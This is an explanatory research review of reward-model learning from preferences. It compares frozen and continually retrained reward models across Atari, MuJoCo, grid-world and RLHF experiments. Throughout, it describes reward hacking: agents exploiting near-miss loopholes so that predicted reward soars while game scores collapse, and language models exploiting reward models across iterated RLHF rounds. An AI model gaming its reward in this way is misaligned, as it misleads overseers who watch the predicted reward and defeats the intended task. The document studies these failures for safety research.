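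The experiment doesn't separate the effect of when the labels were gathered from the effect of which behavior they covered. The frozen model had no labels on the behavior that the agent developed after the freeze, and labels borrowed from a more advanced agent might have filled that gap. But because labeling continued in a matching run, the result suggests that even this mild form of freezing hurts performance in simulated robot tasks.

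### A frozen model fitted to random behavior

The closest recent counterpart to the 2017 start-only runs had a different outcome. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) fitted a reward model to data from a random policy, froze it, and then trained agents on its predictions in three MuJoCo tasks (Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah), with ten runs in each. On average, these agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward, a result the paper calls perhaps surprising.

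The reward model's task was easier than in 2017 because it learned from a numerical reward at every time step instead of a few hundred comparisons. The tasks probably helped too. Rewards in Ant and HalfCheetah depend largely on forward speed, and a robot that flails at random will sometimes move forward and sometimes backward. The data can therefore include examples of what raises and lowers the reward, even without any skilled movement. In Pong, a random player loses almost every point. On this reading, early data need to include the kinds of events that raise and lower the reward, and the level of skill matters less.

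Although the runs succeeded on average, in one Ant run the agent exploited errors in the frozen model. Its predicted reward rose far above any true reward it could have earned, while its true reward collapsed. Three of the ten Ant runs and three of the ten HalfCheetah runs also ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. A failure that affects one run in ten would usually not appear in an experiment with only three runs per game, as in the 2017 Atari experiments.

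Opryshko and colleagues also found a much clearer failure in a small grid world called Absent Supervisor. The agent can take a shortcut through a cell, but a supervisor, if present, punishes it for doing so. They fitted the reward model on a version of the task where the supervisor is always present, then trained agents on a version where the supervisor is absent half the time. The true reward penalizes the shortcut in either case. Nine of the ten agents trained on the frozen model scored below the worst agent trained on the true reward. As with the untrained Pong clips, the early data left out a whole class of situations, in this case those without a supervisor.

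Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model to keep it from learning faults they had added to the agent's rewards. In Reacher, for example, a hidden button gives a bonus of 50 if the arm stays in one small region for 15 steps. Random movement almost never triggers these faults, so a model fitted early and then frozen does not learn to value them. A model retrained on everything the agent encountered would have learned the bonus, and the agent would have pursued it.

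Researchers still use frozen preference models in 2026, sometimes in ways that limit the harm from the models' errors. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a reward model to preferences before training a navigation agent, then keeps the model fixed. The agent receives the environment's own reward plus the model's output multiplied by only 0.1 or 0.2. If the model captures only part of what people want, the environment's reward still encourages the agent to reach its goal and avoid collisions, whereas the start-only Pong agent received only the learned reward.

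## The Atari experiment that froze a finished reward model

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs with online labeling and used them to train new agents on nine Atari games. The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained online in any of the games. In three, they learned to exploit the frozen model, and their game scores collapsed. Each model had learned from labels on every stage of the earlier agent's play, so if thin coverage were the only problem with freezing, the new agents should have trained well. They might even have learned faster than the earlier agents, since they got informed rewards from the first step.

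### The agent and the online runs

Christiano and colleagues had already used six of the nine games (BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert and Seaquest) in their 2017 experiments. The other three are harder to explore. In Hero, the player flies through mine shafts and shoots creatures. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches an underground temple for keys and treasure, and in Private Eye, a detective drives around a city looking for suspects and stolen goods. An agent that starts from scratch in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye rarely earns points, and Ibarz and colleagues found that preference labels alone produced no progress in either game.

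They therefore started the agent from demonstrations by an expert game tester, five episodes for each of these three games. The algorithm, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), trains a network to estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random moves. Before the agent starts playing, the network trains on the demonstrations with an extra loss term that pushes the estimate for the expert's action above the estimates for the others. The demonstrations stay in the replay buffer permanently, so training continues to favor the expert's actions for the whole run.

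An online run has 500 iterations of 100,000 steps each, or 50 million steps in total, which is about 39 days of continuous play. The reward model stays fixed during each iteration, for nearly two hours of play. It then trains for 6,250 batches on all the labels so far, including new ones on random clips of the latest play. When people did the labeling, their answers arrived only about every 12 iterations. In the frozen-model test, the reward model stays fixed for all 50 million steps.

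For that test, Ibarz and colleagues took the runs with the full schedule of 6,800 labels, froze the reward model from the best run in each game, and trained a new agent from scratch. Only the experiments with a synthetic labeler had several runs to choose from, so the frozen models almost certainly learned from error-free labels. The new agent probably began with the demonstrations too, though the paper doesn't say so. Without them, its score in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye could hardly have risen high enough to collapse later.

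### Nine games, three collapses

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent trained on the frozen model ended far below the agents trained online. In the other six games, freezing made no large difference in either direction. The paper shows the frozen-model scores as bars without printing the numbers, but its appendices give average online scores, along with those of the same algorithm trained on the true reward and those of the human demonstrator:

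| Game | Trained online on a reward model | Trained on the true reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |

The online scores come from runs in which software added labels by ranking clips of the expert above clips of the agent's earliest play. They roughly indicate how much the new agents could lose, but higher scores are possible. In Hero, online training reached only a third of the score that the algorithm gets from the true reward, though the true-reward agent's task is easier because it sees a reward at every step. In Private Eye, online training scored higher than training on the true reward.

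No game showed a clear improvement when a new agent trained on the finished reward model. If the changing rewards in online training hurt an agent's performance, the finished model should have given the new agent an advantage, especially since that model came from the best of three runs while the online scores average all three. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that training the agent and the reward model together is not a problem in itself.

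Pong is one of the six games that freezing the reward model did not harm. In 2017, reward models trained only on play by untrained agents led some Pong agents into endless rallies. The finished 2018 model was also trained on labels from the rest of the game, and freezing it did not cause such rallies. This supports the view that the 2017 failure came from poor coverage, though the 2018 agent also used a different learning algorithm and learned from demonstrations.

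Later papers may give a more one-sided picture of the experiment. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), for example, covers it in one sentence, which describes the three collapses but not the six other games.

### Rising predictions, falling scores

For each of the three games, Ibarz and colleagues plot one new agent's average game score and average predicted reward during training. Once the agent finds the exploit, its predicted reward rises dramatically while its game score plummets, so anyone who watched only the predicted reward would think the agent was playing its best.

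The curves also show that the agents maximized the predicted reward very well, and the synthetic labeler rules out bad labels. The remaining explanation is the reward model, which had fitted its labels but still assigned high reward to bad play.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues' paper, apparently looking at these curves, asked whether the method had the right objective and whether the score at the end of training was still acceptable. The final score was not acceptable, but the curves come from training on a frozen reward model, which Ibarz and colleagues stress in the published caption is contrary to their proposed method.

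Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reprinted a plot from the experiment in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as their example of "reward gaming", in which an agent exploits a fault in its reward function. They distinguish this from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by changing the code. The Atari agents did not tamper with the reward process, but found ways of playing that the reward model scored too highly.

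### What the agents learned to do

Ibarz and colleagues published videos of the exploits. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a catalog of systems that satisfied the literal wording of an objective without achieving its purpose, briefly describes the exploits. DeepMind (2020), whose researchers collected such cases, put the number at around 60. The catalog credits the three Atari entries to Jan Leike, one of the researchers who ran the experiment.

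In Hero, the reward model rewarded actions that seemed likely to hit a spider but barely missed it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it rewarded a move that seemed to lead to grabbing a key too early, and the agent made the move without getting the key. In Private Eye, the agent earned predicted reward for actions that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect, without capturing one.

All three agents took the steps leading up to a valuable event but left out the event itself. The entries don't include how often this happened, but predicted reward could hardly have climbed so far unless the agents did it repeatedly.

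Leike and colleagues raise another possible source of reward gaming, adversarial inputs, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network misinterpret them. An agent in a game can't edit the screen directly, so it would have to produce such images through its play. The Atari exploits seem more ordinary. A shot that just misses a spider looks like one that hits, and a person watching the video can see why a network might confuse the two.

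### Right totals, loose timing

Ibarz and colleagues checked a finished reward model against the game score by plotting total predicted reward against total true reward over stretches of play. If the model matched the score up to scale and a constant, the points would lie on a straight line. Over 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute of play, the totals generally matched well with synthetic labels. Over 25 steps, the length of a clip, they matched less closely. The paper attributes the exploits to this difference, because the model gets the amount of reward about right but not its timing, which an agent can take advantage of in some games.

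Preference labels only loosely constrain the timing of reward because they record which clip was better, not which moment made it better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grabbing a key is worth 3 units of reward and the agent always reaches for the key three steps before grabbing it. A correct reward model gives 0 for the reach and 3 for the grab, while a badly timed one gives 2 for the reach and 1 for the grab. Both models give the same total reward to any clip that contains both moments or neither, so they differ only on clips that start or end between the two. A 25-step clip can be placed in 25 ways that include the reach, and only 3 of those end before the grab. If few clips show a key at all, the labels may hardly ever include such a case.

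Over 1,000 steps of normal play, the two models also give nearly the same total reward, because every reach leads to a grab. But an agent that reaches for the key and pulls back ten times gets a total reward of 20 from the badly timed model and 0 from the correct one. The reward model's input covers only four steps, about a quarter of a second, so the tenth reach gets as much reward as the first.

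This would have been hard to predict from the plots of predicted against true reward, because Ibarz and colleagues made them with the policy from the successful online run, which presumably completed most of its grabs. A good match on that policy's behavior is only weak evidence that the reward model is accurate for a policy that has learned to stop short. This is the distribution shift that the theory describes, and it occurred in a model trained on thousands of labels.

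The agent's short horizon may have made the problem worse, because the reward model was most accurate over stretches far longer than that horizon. DQfD discounts future reward by 1% per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and one 1,000 steps away for less than 0.01%.

Rare rewards add to the difficulty. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, most stretches of play earn nothing, so many comparisons are ties between two clips with no reward. Preferences also convey the size of a reward poorly. A clip worth 10 gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. The model can learn the difference only from other comparisons that happen to link the two amounts.

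None of this need show up in the training loss. Each tie adds at least 0.693 to the loss, however good the model is, so the lowest possible average depends on the share of ties. Ibarz and colleagues report how far above this minimum the reward models stayed in eight of the games, and the figures have little to do with which games later collapsed:

| Game | Training loss of the reward model | New agent on the frozen model |
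|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Fairly close to the minimum | Score collapsed |
| BeamRider, Breakout | Fairly close to the minimum | No large difference |
| Hero | 50% to 100% above | Score collapsed |
| Qbert, Seaquest | 50% to 100% above | No large difference |
| Enduro | More than four times the minimum | No large difference |

The reward model fit the labels worst in Enduro, yet the agent still played well after the model was frozen. Enduro's score rises continuously with the car's speed, so the synthetic labeler will prefer one of two nearly identical clips because of a single point. The reward model misses these small differences but learns that crashes are bad, which is enough for the agent to play well. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model reproduced the labels but still had a loophole. Metz and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion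 for simulated robots.

### Exploits that came and went

Agents also exploited their reward models during online training. Ibarz and colleagues saw cases in which the game score dropped while the predicted reward rose, as in the three collapses, but these drops were temporary. They happened especially with noisy labels. In the noise experiments, the synthetic labeler made mistakes at a set rate. Human labelers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons, and synthetic noise at that level did little harm to the final score in most games, though it did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The paper doesn't report how many runs had temporary drops or how long they lasted.

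Ibarz and colleagues compare closing such loopholes with online labels to adversarial training, in which researchers add the inputs that fool a network to its training data. In the key example, the labeler eventually compares a failed reach with a clip where nothing happens. Both are worth 0, so the labeler calls it a tie. The badly timed model predicts 2 for the failed reach and 0 for the other clip, so the loss on this comparison is 1.13 instead of the minimum of 0.69. Training then pushes the two predictions together. A few dozen ties like this would remove most of the incentive to reach and pull back. If some labels wrongly favor the failed reach, the correction takes longer, which fits the link between noise and temporary drops.

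In one respect, these episodes are better evidence for online labeling than the frozen-model test. A single agent found an exploit and then abandoned it while labels kept coming in, so a change of agent cannot explain the recovery. However, there is no copy of the same run in which labeling stopped when the score began to fall.

### How much nine frozen models can show

In their discussion, Ibarz and colleagues write that they "only found persistent reward hacking when the preference feedback was frozen", and they take this as a sign that online feedback is effective in preventing it in Atari. They had much more evidence for the online condition than for the frozen one. They trained agents online in at least three setups, with four label schedules, nine games and three runs each, for a total of more than 300 runs with synthetic labels. For the frozen condition, they used one reward model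 per game, all from the same label schedule. A reward model from another run might have had different loopholes in the same three games, or a loophole in Pong.

The test also stopped the labeling and switched to a new agent at the same time. The new agent learns to play competently by its own route, and along the way it may try near misses that the first agent never tried and the labels never covered. Two extra runs per game would have helped to separate these effects. In one, the original agent would keep training against the frozen model. In the other, the new agent would start with the finished model while labeling continued. If the new agent then tried near misses and dropped them, the new labels would be the likely reason.

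An online reward model also shifts a little with every refit, even when the latest labels don't concern the exploit. An agent may need many iterations to perfect a near miss, and a model that changes every 100,000 steps could happen to stop rewarding it before then. A frozen model keeps the same loophole for 50 million steps. Refitting the model on the old labels alone would show how much these shifts matter.

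Leike and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Atari paper, call its experiments and those of 2017 "preliminary". They count the online Atari runs among the few cases in which researchers had avoided reward gaming in practice. They say that whether this would hold elsewhere is one of the biggest open questions about reward modeling, and possibly its greatest weakness.

Even within Atari, the claim depends on what counts as hacking. Misaligned human labels caused lasting failures in some online runs, and agents trained on synthetic labels failed in Seaquest. In this game, the player commands a submarine that must surface for air and to deliver rescued divers. The online agents did not learn to surface in any setup. In the runs with extra labels from the demonstrations, they averaged about 500 points, against 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues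 had hidden the end of each game from the agent and substituted a small penalty, which the extra time for shooting enemies underwater made up for. The labels also did not reflect how much more a full load of divers is worth than a few more enemies. Labeling throughout these runs did not help because the new labels had the same faults as the old. This is a persistent failure under online labeling if judged by the game score, but staying underwater may have been a reasonable way to play under the synthetic labeler's reward, given its small penalty.

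## Retraining tests: does the final reward model work for a new agent?

Continual retraining keeps a reward model accurate around the behavior of the agent that trains alongside it, but training a new agent on the finished model requires it to be accurate elsewhere too. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models in nine Atari games, the agents exploited the model in three. They tested only one frozen model per game, which was too few to show what makes a model fail. Five years later, McKinney and colleagues trained many reward models on the same simple tasks, changing one training condition at a time, and tested each model by training new agents on it.

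### Better samplers, worse relearners

The main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns true reward for running forward and loses a little for using large forces. This reward is close to a linear function of the reward model's inputs, so it should be easy to learn.

Each run used 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, collected in 50 rounds of 40. The synthetic labeler was stochastic, so it sometimes picked the worse clip. Between rounds, the sampler trained with an off-policy algorithm, and the researchers rescored its stored experience each time they refit the reward model.

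McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained between rounds but kept the number of labels the same. The sampler trained for 20,000 steps per round in a run of 1 million steps, and for 160,000 per round in a run of 8 million. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times, froze the ten final models and trained five relearners on each, which made 50 relearners per setting.

Longer training raised the sampler's true return but lowered the relearners', so the settings with the best samplers produced the worst reward models for new agents. Someone who looked only at the sampler, as most papers do, would choose 8 million steps and miss the drop in the relearners' return.

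The relearners used the same learning algorithm and settings as the samplers, except that the code normalized the reward slightly differently. This difference was the same for every training length, so it cannot explain why longer sampler training made relearners worse.

### Too few clips of beginners

To look for a cause, McKinney and colleagues compared the labeled clips from one 1-million-step run and one 8-million-step run. The short run's clips covered the whole range of true reward fairly well, while the long run's clips were concentrated at the high end. The researchers suggest that a reward model trained mostly on clips of good running overfits to them and gives poor guidance to an agent that cannot run yet.

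This example uses invented numbers to show how the same 2,000 labels could be distributed so differently. Suppose the robot needs 600,000 steps to learn to run, and each round's labels cover only its newest clips. In the short training run, 30 of the 50 rounds come before that point, so 1,200 labels are for clips of clumsy movement. In the long training run, fewer than four rounds do, so only about 150 labels are for such clips.

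The sampler trained on earlier versions of the reward model while it still performed poorly, but the relearner has to get through that stage with the final version.

A reward model can fail a beginner in two ways. It may overrate some kind of clumsy movement, which the relearner then perfects, or it may give all clumsy movement about the same reward, so that the relearner has nothing to improve on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyze this lack of guidance for language models. Their central quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the predicted reward differs among the outputs that a policy is likely to produce. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

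$$\left(\text{reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy can be nearly useless for another. In their proof, Razin and colleagues construct two reward models that each give a high reward to a different good answer and the same low reward to everything else. A policy that almost never produces the answer one model favors will almost always get the same low reward from that model, and may take arbitrarily long to improve. The same policy may improve quickly with the other reward model.

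Their experiments show that even correct rankings do not prevent this. They compressed the true reward so that it still ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them scores that were very close together. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly when trained on this reward than on less accurate reward models, which ranked at most 66% of pairs of its own outputs correctly but gave them scores that were further apart. In a test with four public reward models, which one produced the highest true reward depended on the starting language model.

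The HalfCheetah results don't show whether the relearners exploited the reward model or got no guidance from it. A relearner's predicted reward would help to distinguish the two, since it would climb in the first case and stay low in the second. To test the hypothesis directly, one could add a few hundred labels on beginners' clips to the long run's data, refit the model and train new relearners. McKinney and colleagues did not run this test, and their evidence for the hypothesis is the difference between the two sets of clips.

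A follow-up experiment by McKinney and colleagues gives reason for caution, because longer sampler training did not make relearners significantly worse. The agent started in one corner of a 10-by-10 grid and earned a reward of 10 for reaching another corner. Relearners did slightly better than their samplers. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the grid is too simple for a gradual decline, because a sampler either finds the best policy for its reward model in every round, and a relearner then does equally well, or explores too little, and reward learning fails altogether.

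Experiments with language models partly test whether mixing old and new labels helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labeling, reward-model fitting and policy training. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, labeled by a much larger reward model. When comparing ways of using the labels, they restarted the language model from the same checkpoint in every round, so each reward model trained a fresh policy.

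Reward models fitted to the labels from all rounds did best, but they also had up to four times as many labels. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds but used no more labels than one round provides, the result was only slightly better than with the newest labels alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the number of labels, and a little from mixing rounds. The test is also easier than the HalfCheetah one, because the restarted language model can already write sensible answers, while a new robot moves at random.

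### Spurious rewards in an unvisited room

The clearest relearning failures that McKinney and colleagues report occur in a 20-by-20 grid, which is small enough to inspect cell by cell. A wall with a two-cell gap divides the grid into an inside and an outside half, and the agent earns true reward for staying inside. Samplers mostly stay there, so the labels contain little information about the outside.

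The researchers ran reward learning 20 times. When they used a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. The networks had assigned spuriously high rewards to some cells outside the room. If one of these rewards exceeded everything available inside, the best policy under the model was to leave.

In this task the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for the frozen model directly, rather than training the relearner by trial and error. A high reward anywhere on the grid would therefore affect the result, even if an exploring agent was unlikely to find it. Computing the policy directly also rules out a poor learning algorithm as the cause of the failures.

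McKinney and colleagues then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five. They trained each on its own random resample of the labels, normalized the outputs separately and used the average as the reward. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same as before, so evaluating them alone would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

Averaging helps because the five networks mostly agree on the labeled cells and disagree on the others. Where they disagree, one network's spurious high reward is diluted by four ordinary ones. If each network's error on an unlabeled cell has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ, the average of k networks has an error with standard deviation

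$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

Suppose the best inside cell has a predicted reward of 2, and a network's predictions for 200 outside cells are drawn at random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected maximum of these draws is about 2.75, so the agent leaves. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the expected maximum to 1.23, so the agent stays inside. But if the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum is about 2.13 and the agent leaves.

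Averaging reward models probably helps more in the grid than it would with images or joint angles. The networks received each grid cell as a separate input, with no indication of which cells were neighbors. Training on the labeled cells therefore never changed the input weights for an unlabeled cell, and its predicted reward depended heavily on each network's random initial weights. Networks that process images or joint angles extrapolate from their training data, and those trained on the same labels can make the same errors. In Atari, if five models all rewarded a near miss, their average would too.

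McKinney and colleagues used only single networks in HalfCheetah, so they did not test whether an ensemble would reverse the decline there. They warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training may not fix relearning failures at a larger scale. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the reward models from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters, this brought no significant gain over using the latest model. With 160 million, ensembles improved considerably and came close to the results of pooling all the labels.

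### The right behavior from the wrong feature

A successful retraining test doesn't show that the reward model has learned the intended goal. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined what reward models' predictions depended on. They trained the models by regression to the true reward on an expert's play. This gives more information than preferences would, so labeling errors and vague comparisons cannot explain their findings.

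The researchers began with saliency maps, which show how strongly a network's output reacts to each part of its input. For simple grids, they calculated the effect of a small change in each pixel, and for Atari they blurred one region of the screen at a time. A saliency map suggests what the model may be computing. To test these explanations, they built artificial inputs for which different explanations predict different outputs.

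In one grid, a goal block appears in one of two corners, and the agent earns 1 for covering it. The reward model receives the images before and after each move. Calculating the true reward requires both images, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent has reached it. The saliency maps showed that the model relied almost entirely on the second image.

Michaud and colleagues guessed that the reward model simply detected whether a goal was visible, since an agent that reaches the goal covers it. They confirmed this with artificial inputs. When they erased the goal, the model predicted a reward of about 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they showed two goals and the agent covered one, the model predicted about 0 instead of 1. With many goals on the grid, the prediction was negative.

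New agents trained with the model nevertheless did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, both in the original grid and in a new grid with goals in both corners. The model's predictions closely matched the true reward in the original grid. They were wrong in the new grid, but covering a goal still earned more (about 0) than not covering one (slightly less than 0). Michaud and colleagues point out that the model would fail completely if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, because agents would learn to seek out that object.

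A reward model can therefore be good enough to train an agent, or even several new agents, without being a reusable statement of the goal. This matters to anyone who wants to train a more powerful agent on the same reward model later, which is one of the uses McKinney and colleagues have in mind, or to use the model in a changed environment.

The same study found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied on the score display. Seaquest updates the displayed score at the moment the agent earns a reward, so the model only has to detect that the digits have changed. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, so it doesn't help the model, which relied mainly on the position of the ball. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score from Atari tests of reward learning, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017.

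They then trained new agents on these models for 10 million steps, with the score visible and with it removed:

| Game | Score display | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display made the Seaquest model's predictions much noisier, but agents trained on those predictions reached 58% of the return that agents achieved with the true reward under the same conditions, compared with 41% when the display was visible. Saliency maps correctly identified the feature that the model depended on, but they could not be used to predict how much removing it would affect an agent. The researchers also warn that a map without obvious faults may give false confidence.

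Measuring the distance between a learned reward and the true one has a related problem, because very different rewards can favor the same behavior. For example, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change the best policy, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the next step's reward. Along a path, each intermediate state's Φ is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so these terms cancel.

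EPIC distance removes such differences, and differences in scale, before comparing two rewards. McKinney and colleagues calculated it for their 10-by-10 grid and found that the distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but the relearners did no worse. Training a new agent remains the most direct test, although it covers only the environment and starting policy that the experimenter chooses.

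### When the new agent does better

More recent studies do not all agree with the HalfCheetah result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites that result as the reason for its own retraining test, in which new policies mostly did well.

In an experiment on Arctic shipping, new agents did far better than the agent trained alongside the reward model. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The demonstrations were 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers. In the adversarial version of the method, the reward model is continually retrained, without a labeler, to distinguish the agent's routes from the real ones.

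Because the ships' true reward is unknown, the researchers measured how often an agent reached its destination. Agents trained from scratch on the frozen reward model did so in 59% of episodes, compared with 9% for an agent that moved at random. The researchers also tested a version that inferred each ship's individual preferences. New agents again succeeded in 59% of episodes, but the agent trained alongside this reward model succeeded in only 4%, so its performance alone would have wrongly suggested that the reward model was unusable. The new agents may have done better because their reward was fixed while the original agent's kept changing, but the study does not test this.

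The agents trained on the frozen models still took indirect routes. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues computed routes from these rewards without training an agent, the routes were 12 to 14 times too long. A simpler, linear reward produced the most realistic computed routes but was the easiest to exploit. An agent trained on it reached its destination in up to 38.5% of episodes before the rate fell to 17.5% as it learned to loiter in high-reward areas, a decline that a short retraining test would have missed.

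Rewards that better predicted real ships' next moves did not necessarily train new agents better. Among the study's inverse reinforcement learning methods, the one that predicted best gave new agents an average success rate of only 35%, with large differences among three runs. Another implementation predicted less well but reached 81%.

Wolf and colleagues also found that language models were most reliable when restarted from the original checkpoint in each round. Models that continued from the previous round's policy exploited the reward model in the second round and never recovered, even with a better reward model. Their average true reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. With restarting, a small amount of exploitation remained after four rounds.

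Some methods have no sampler, so training a new agent is the natural way to test their rewards. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers a reward from demonstrations only at the end of its procedure. In most settings of a maze task and a simulated kitchen, agents that used this reward performed best or nearly best among the methods compared. For two harder manipulation tasks, the paper checks only whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. The Arctic experiment suggests this is weaker evidence, because a reward can do well on recorded behavior and still train an agent badly.

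A frozen model can also succeed as the only source of reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trains a language model on mathematics problems with a frozen critic, a network that estimates how well an attempt will turn out. The language model solved 37.2% of recent competition problems within eight attempts, compared with 34.4% after ordinary training with a program that checks the answers. In one variant, the language model almost stopped finishing its attempts, and the critic became less reliable. According to the paper, this happened because the critic had never been fitted to such attempts, not because it had deteriorated. Converting the critic's estimates to pass or fail kept the language model from drifting toward such attempts.

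## What changes when the labelers are people

Nearly all the experiments that compare frozen with retrained reward models used synthetic labelers, which answer immediately and always prefer the behavior that scores higher. People make mistakes, answer when they have time, and often have their own idea of good play. Continual retraining can make up for many mistakes and delays. But if people consistently prefer the wrong thing, each new batch of labels reinforces the same error in the reward model.

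### Human labels in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran their full method once per task with human labels, using 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In most robot tasks, human labels were slightly less effective than synthetic ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task. In most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, often matching synthetic runs that had 40% fewer labels (about 3,300).

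These comparisons are rough because each is between a single run with human labels and an average of several runs with synthetic labels, five for the robot tasks and three for the games. One of the researchers labeled two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. Contractors who knew neither the environment nor the algorithm labeled the others.

In the Ant task, human labels worked significantly better than synthetic ones. Contractors had instructions to prefer a robot standing upright and to use its speed only to break ties. This worked as reward shaping, which means rewarding steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself. The environment's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. In Enduro, labelers rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and the agent outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

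When trained on human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, a game where the player hops around a pyramid to change the color of its blocks. This may be because short clips of the game are confusing. With synthetic labels, the agent eventually came close to the results of training on the true reward.

### Labels that come in bursts or come late

Christiano and colleagues planned to collect labels at a smoothly declining rate, so that the labels would follow the agent's changing behavior. They could only approximate this rate because contractors signed up for time slots and worked at uneven speeds. An hour of fast labeling covers only what the agent does in that hour. During the gap that follows, the agent trains on a reward model that receives no new labels, so the model is effectively frozen for a short time.

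Uneven labeling could have a large effect in Atari because the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels. At three to five seconds per query, one contractor working without a break could replace all of them in about two and a half to four hours. A run took about a day, so the model would then have labels collected during only 10% to 17% of the run. In the Hopper task, the agent's progress was irregular because one contractor strayed from the schedule. Christiano and colleagues list uneven labeling, mistakes, and disagreements between contractors as possible reasons for the weaker Atari results, but they did not test these separately.

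In the 2018 Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, people labeled new clips about every six hours. In that time, the agent completed about 12 iterations (1.2 million steps, or about 22 hours of play). The reward model kept training between batches, but only on old labels, so an exploit that appeared just after a batch could spread for 12 iterations before anyone saw it. A synthetic labeler would have judged it after one. Still, a full run had about 40 batches, and human and synthetic labels led to similar scores in most games, so the delay probably did not affect scores much.

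Labeling mistakes at the human rate of 5% to 10% did little damage in most games, probably because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If people compare a scored point with a lost one 100 times and err 10% of the time, about 90 labels still favor the scored point, and more labels make the pattern clearer.

Montezuma's Revenge was the exception, probably because rewards are rare in that game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 50 of 1,000 comparisons include a clip with any reward, and the other 950 should be ties. With a 10% error rate, 45 labels correctly favor the rewarded clip. If every error on a tie is a preference for one clip, another 95 labels favor a clip for no reason.

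### Rewarding the wrong event

Human labels beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider, where Ibarz and colleagues suspect that the labelers' reward shaping helped. Human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, which they attribute partly to reward shaping that went wrong.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and only broken bricks score points. In both Breakout and Pong, the labelers prioritized hitting the ball over scoring. The reward model learned this preference so well that the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because it could then make an easy hit when play restarted. The labelers presumably didn't want this, but they had judged hits one clip at a time.

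Short clips may have encouraged labelers to prefer hits. A clip often ends before the labeler can see whether a hit led to a point. A labeler who must judge only what the clip shows has good reason to favor a clip with a hit over one in which nothing happens, while a synthetic labeler would call a tie. The instructions may also have contributed. Christiano and colleagues' guide for Breakout listed hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking bricks, but their guide for Pong mentioned only getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and keeping it from passing the agent's own. If the 2018 contractors used the same guides, the Pong labelers added the preference for hits themselves.

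In Montezuma's Revenge, people punished the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an attempt to reach a key succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise ends in death, and the key is worth 1. Each attempt is worth 0.1 on average under the game's score, so the agent should keep trying. If the labels teach the reward model to give −0.25 for each death, an attempt is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25, or −0.125, on average. The agent then stands still because that is worth 0, which is more than an attempt.

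More online labels of this kind would not make the agent try again. Most clips of a passive agent show nothing happening, so labelers call a pair of them a tie. If the agent takes a risk and dies, the labelers punish the death again. The labels cover the current policy's behavior, as they should, but the labelers' preferences differ from the score.

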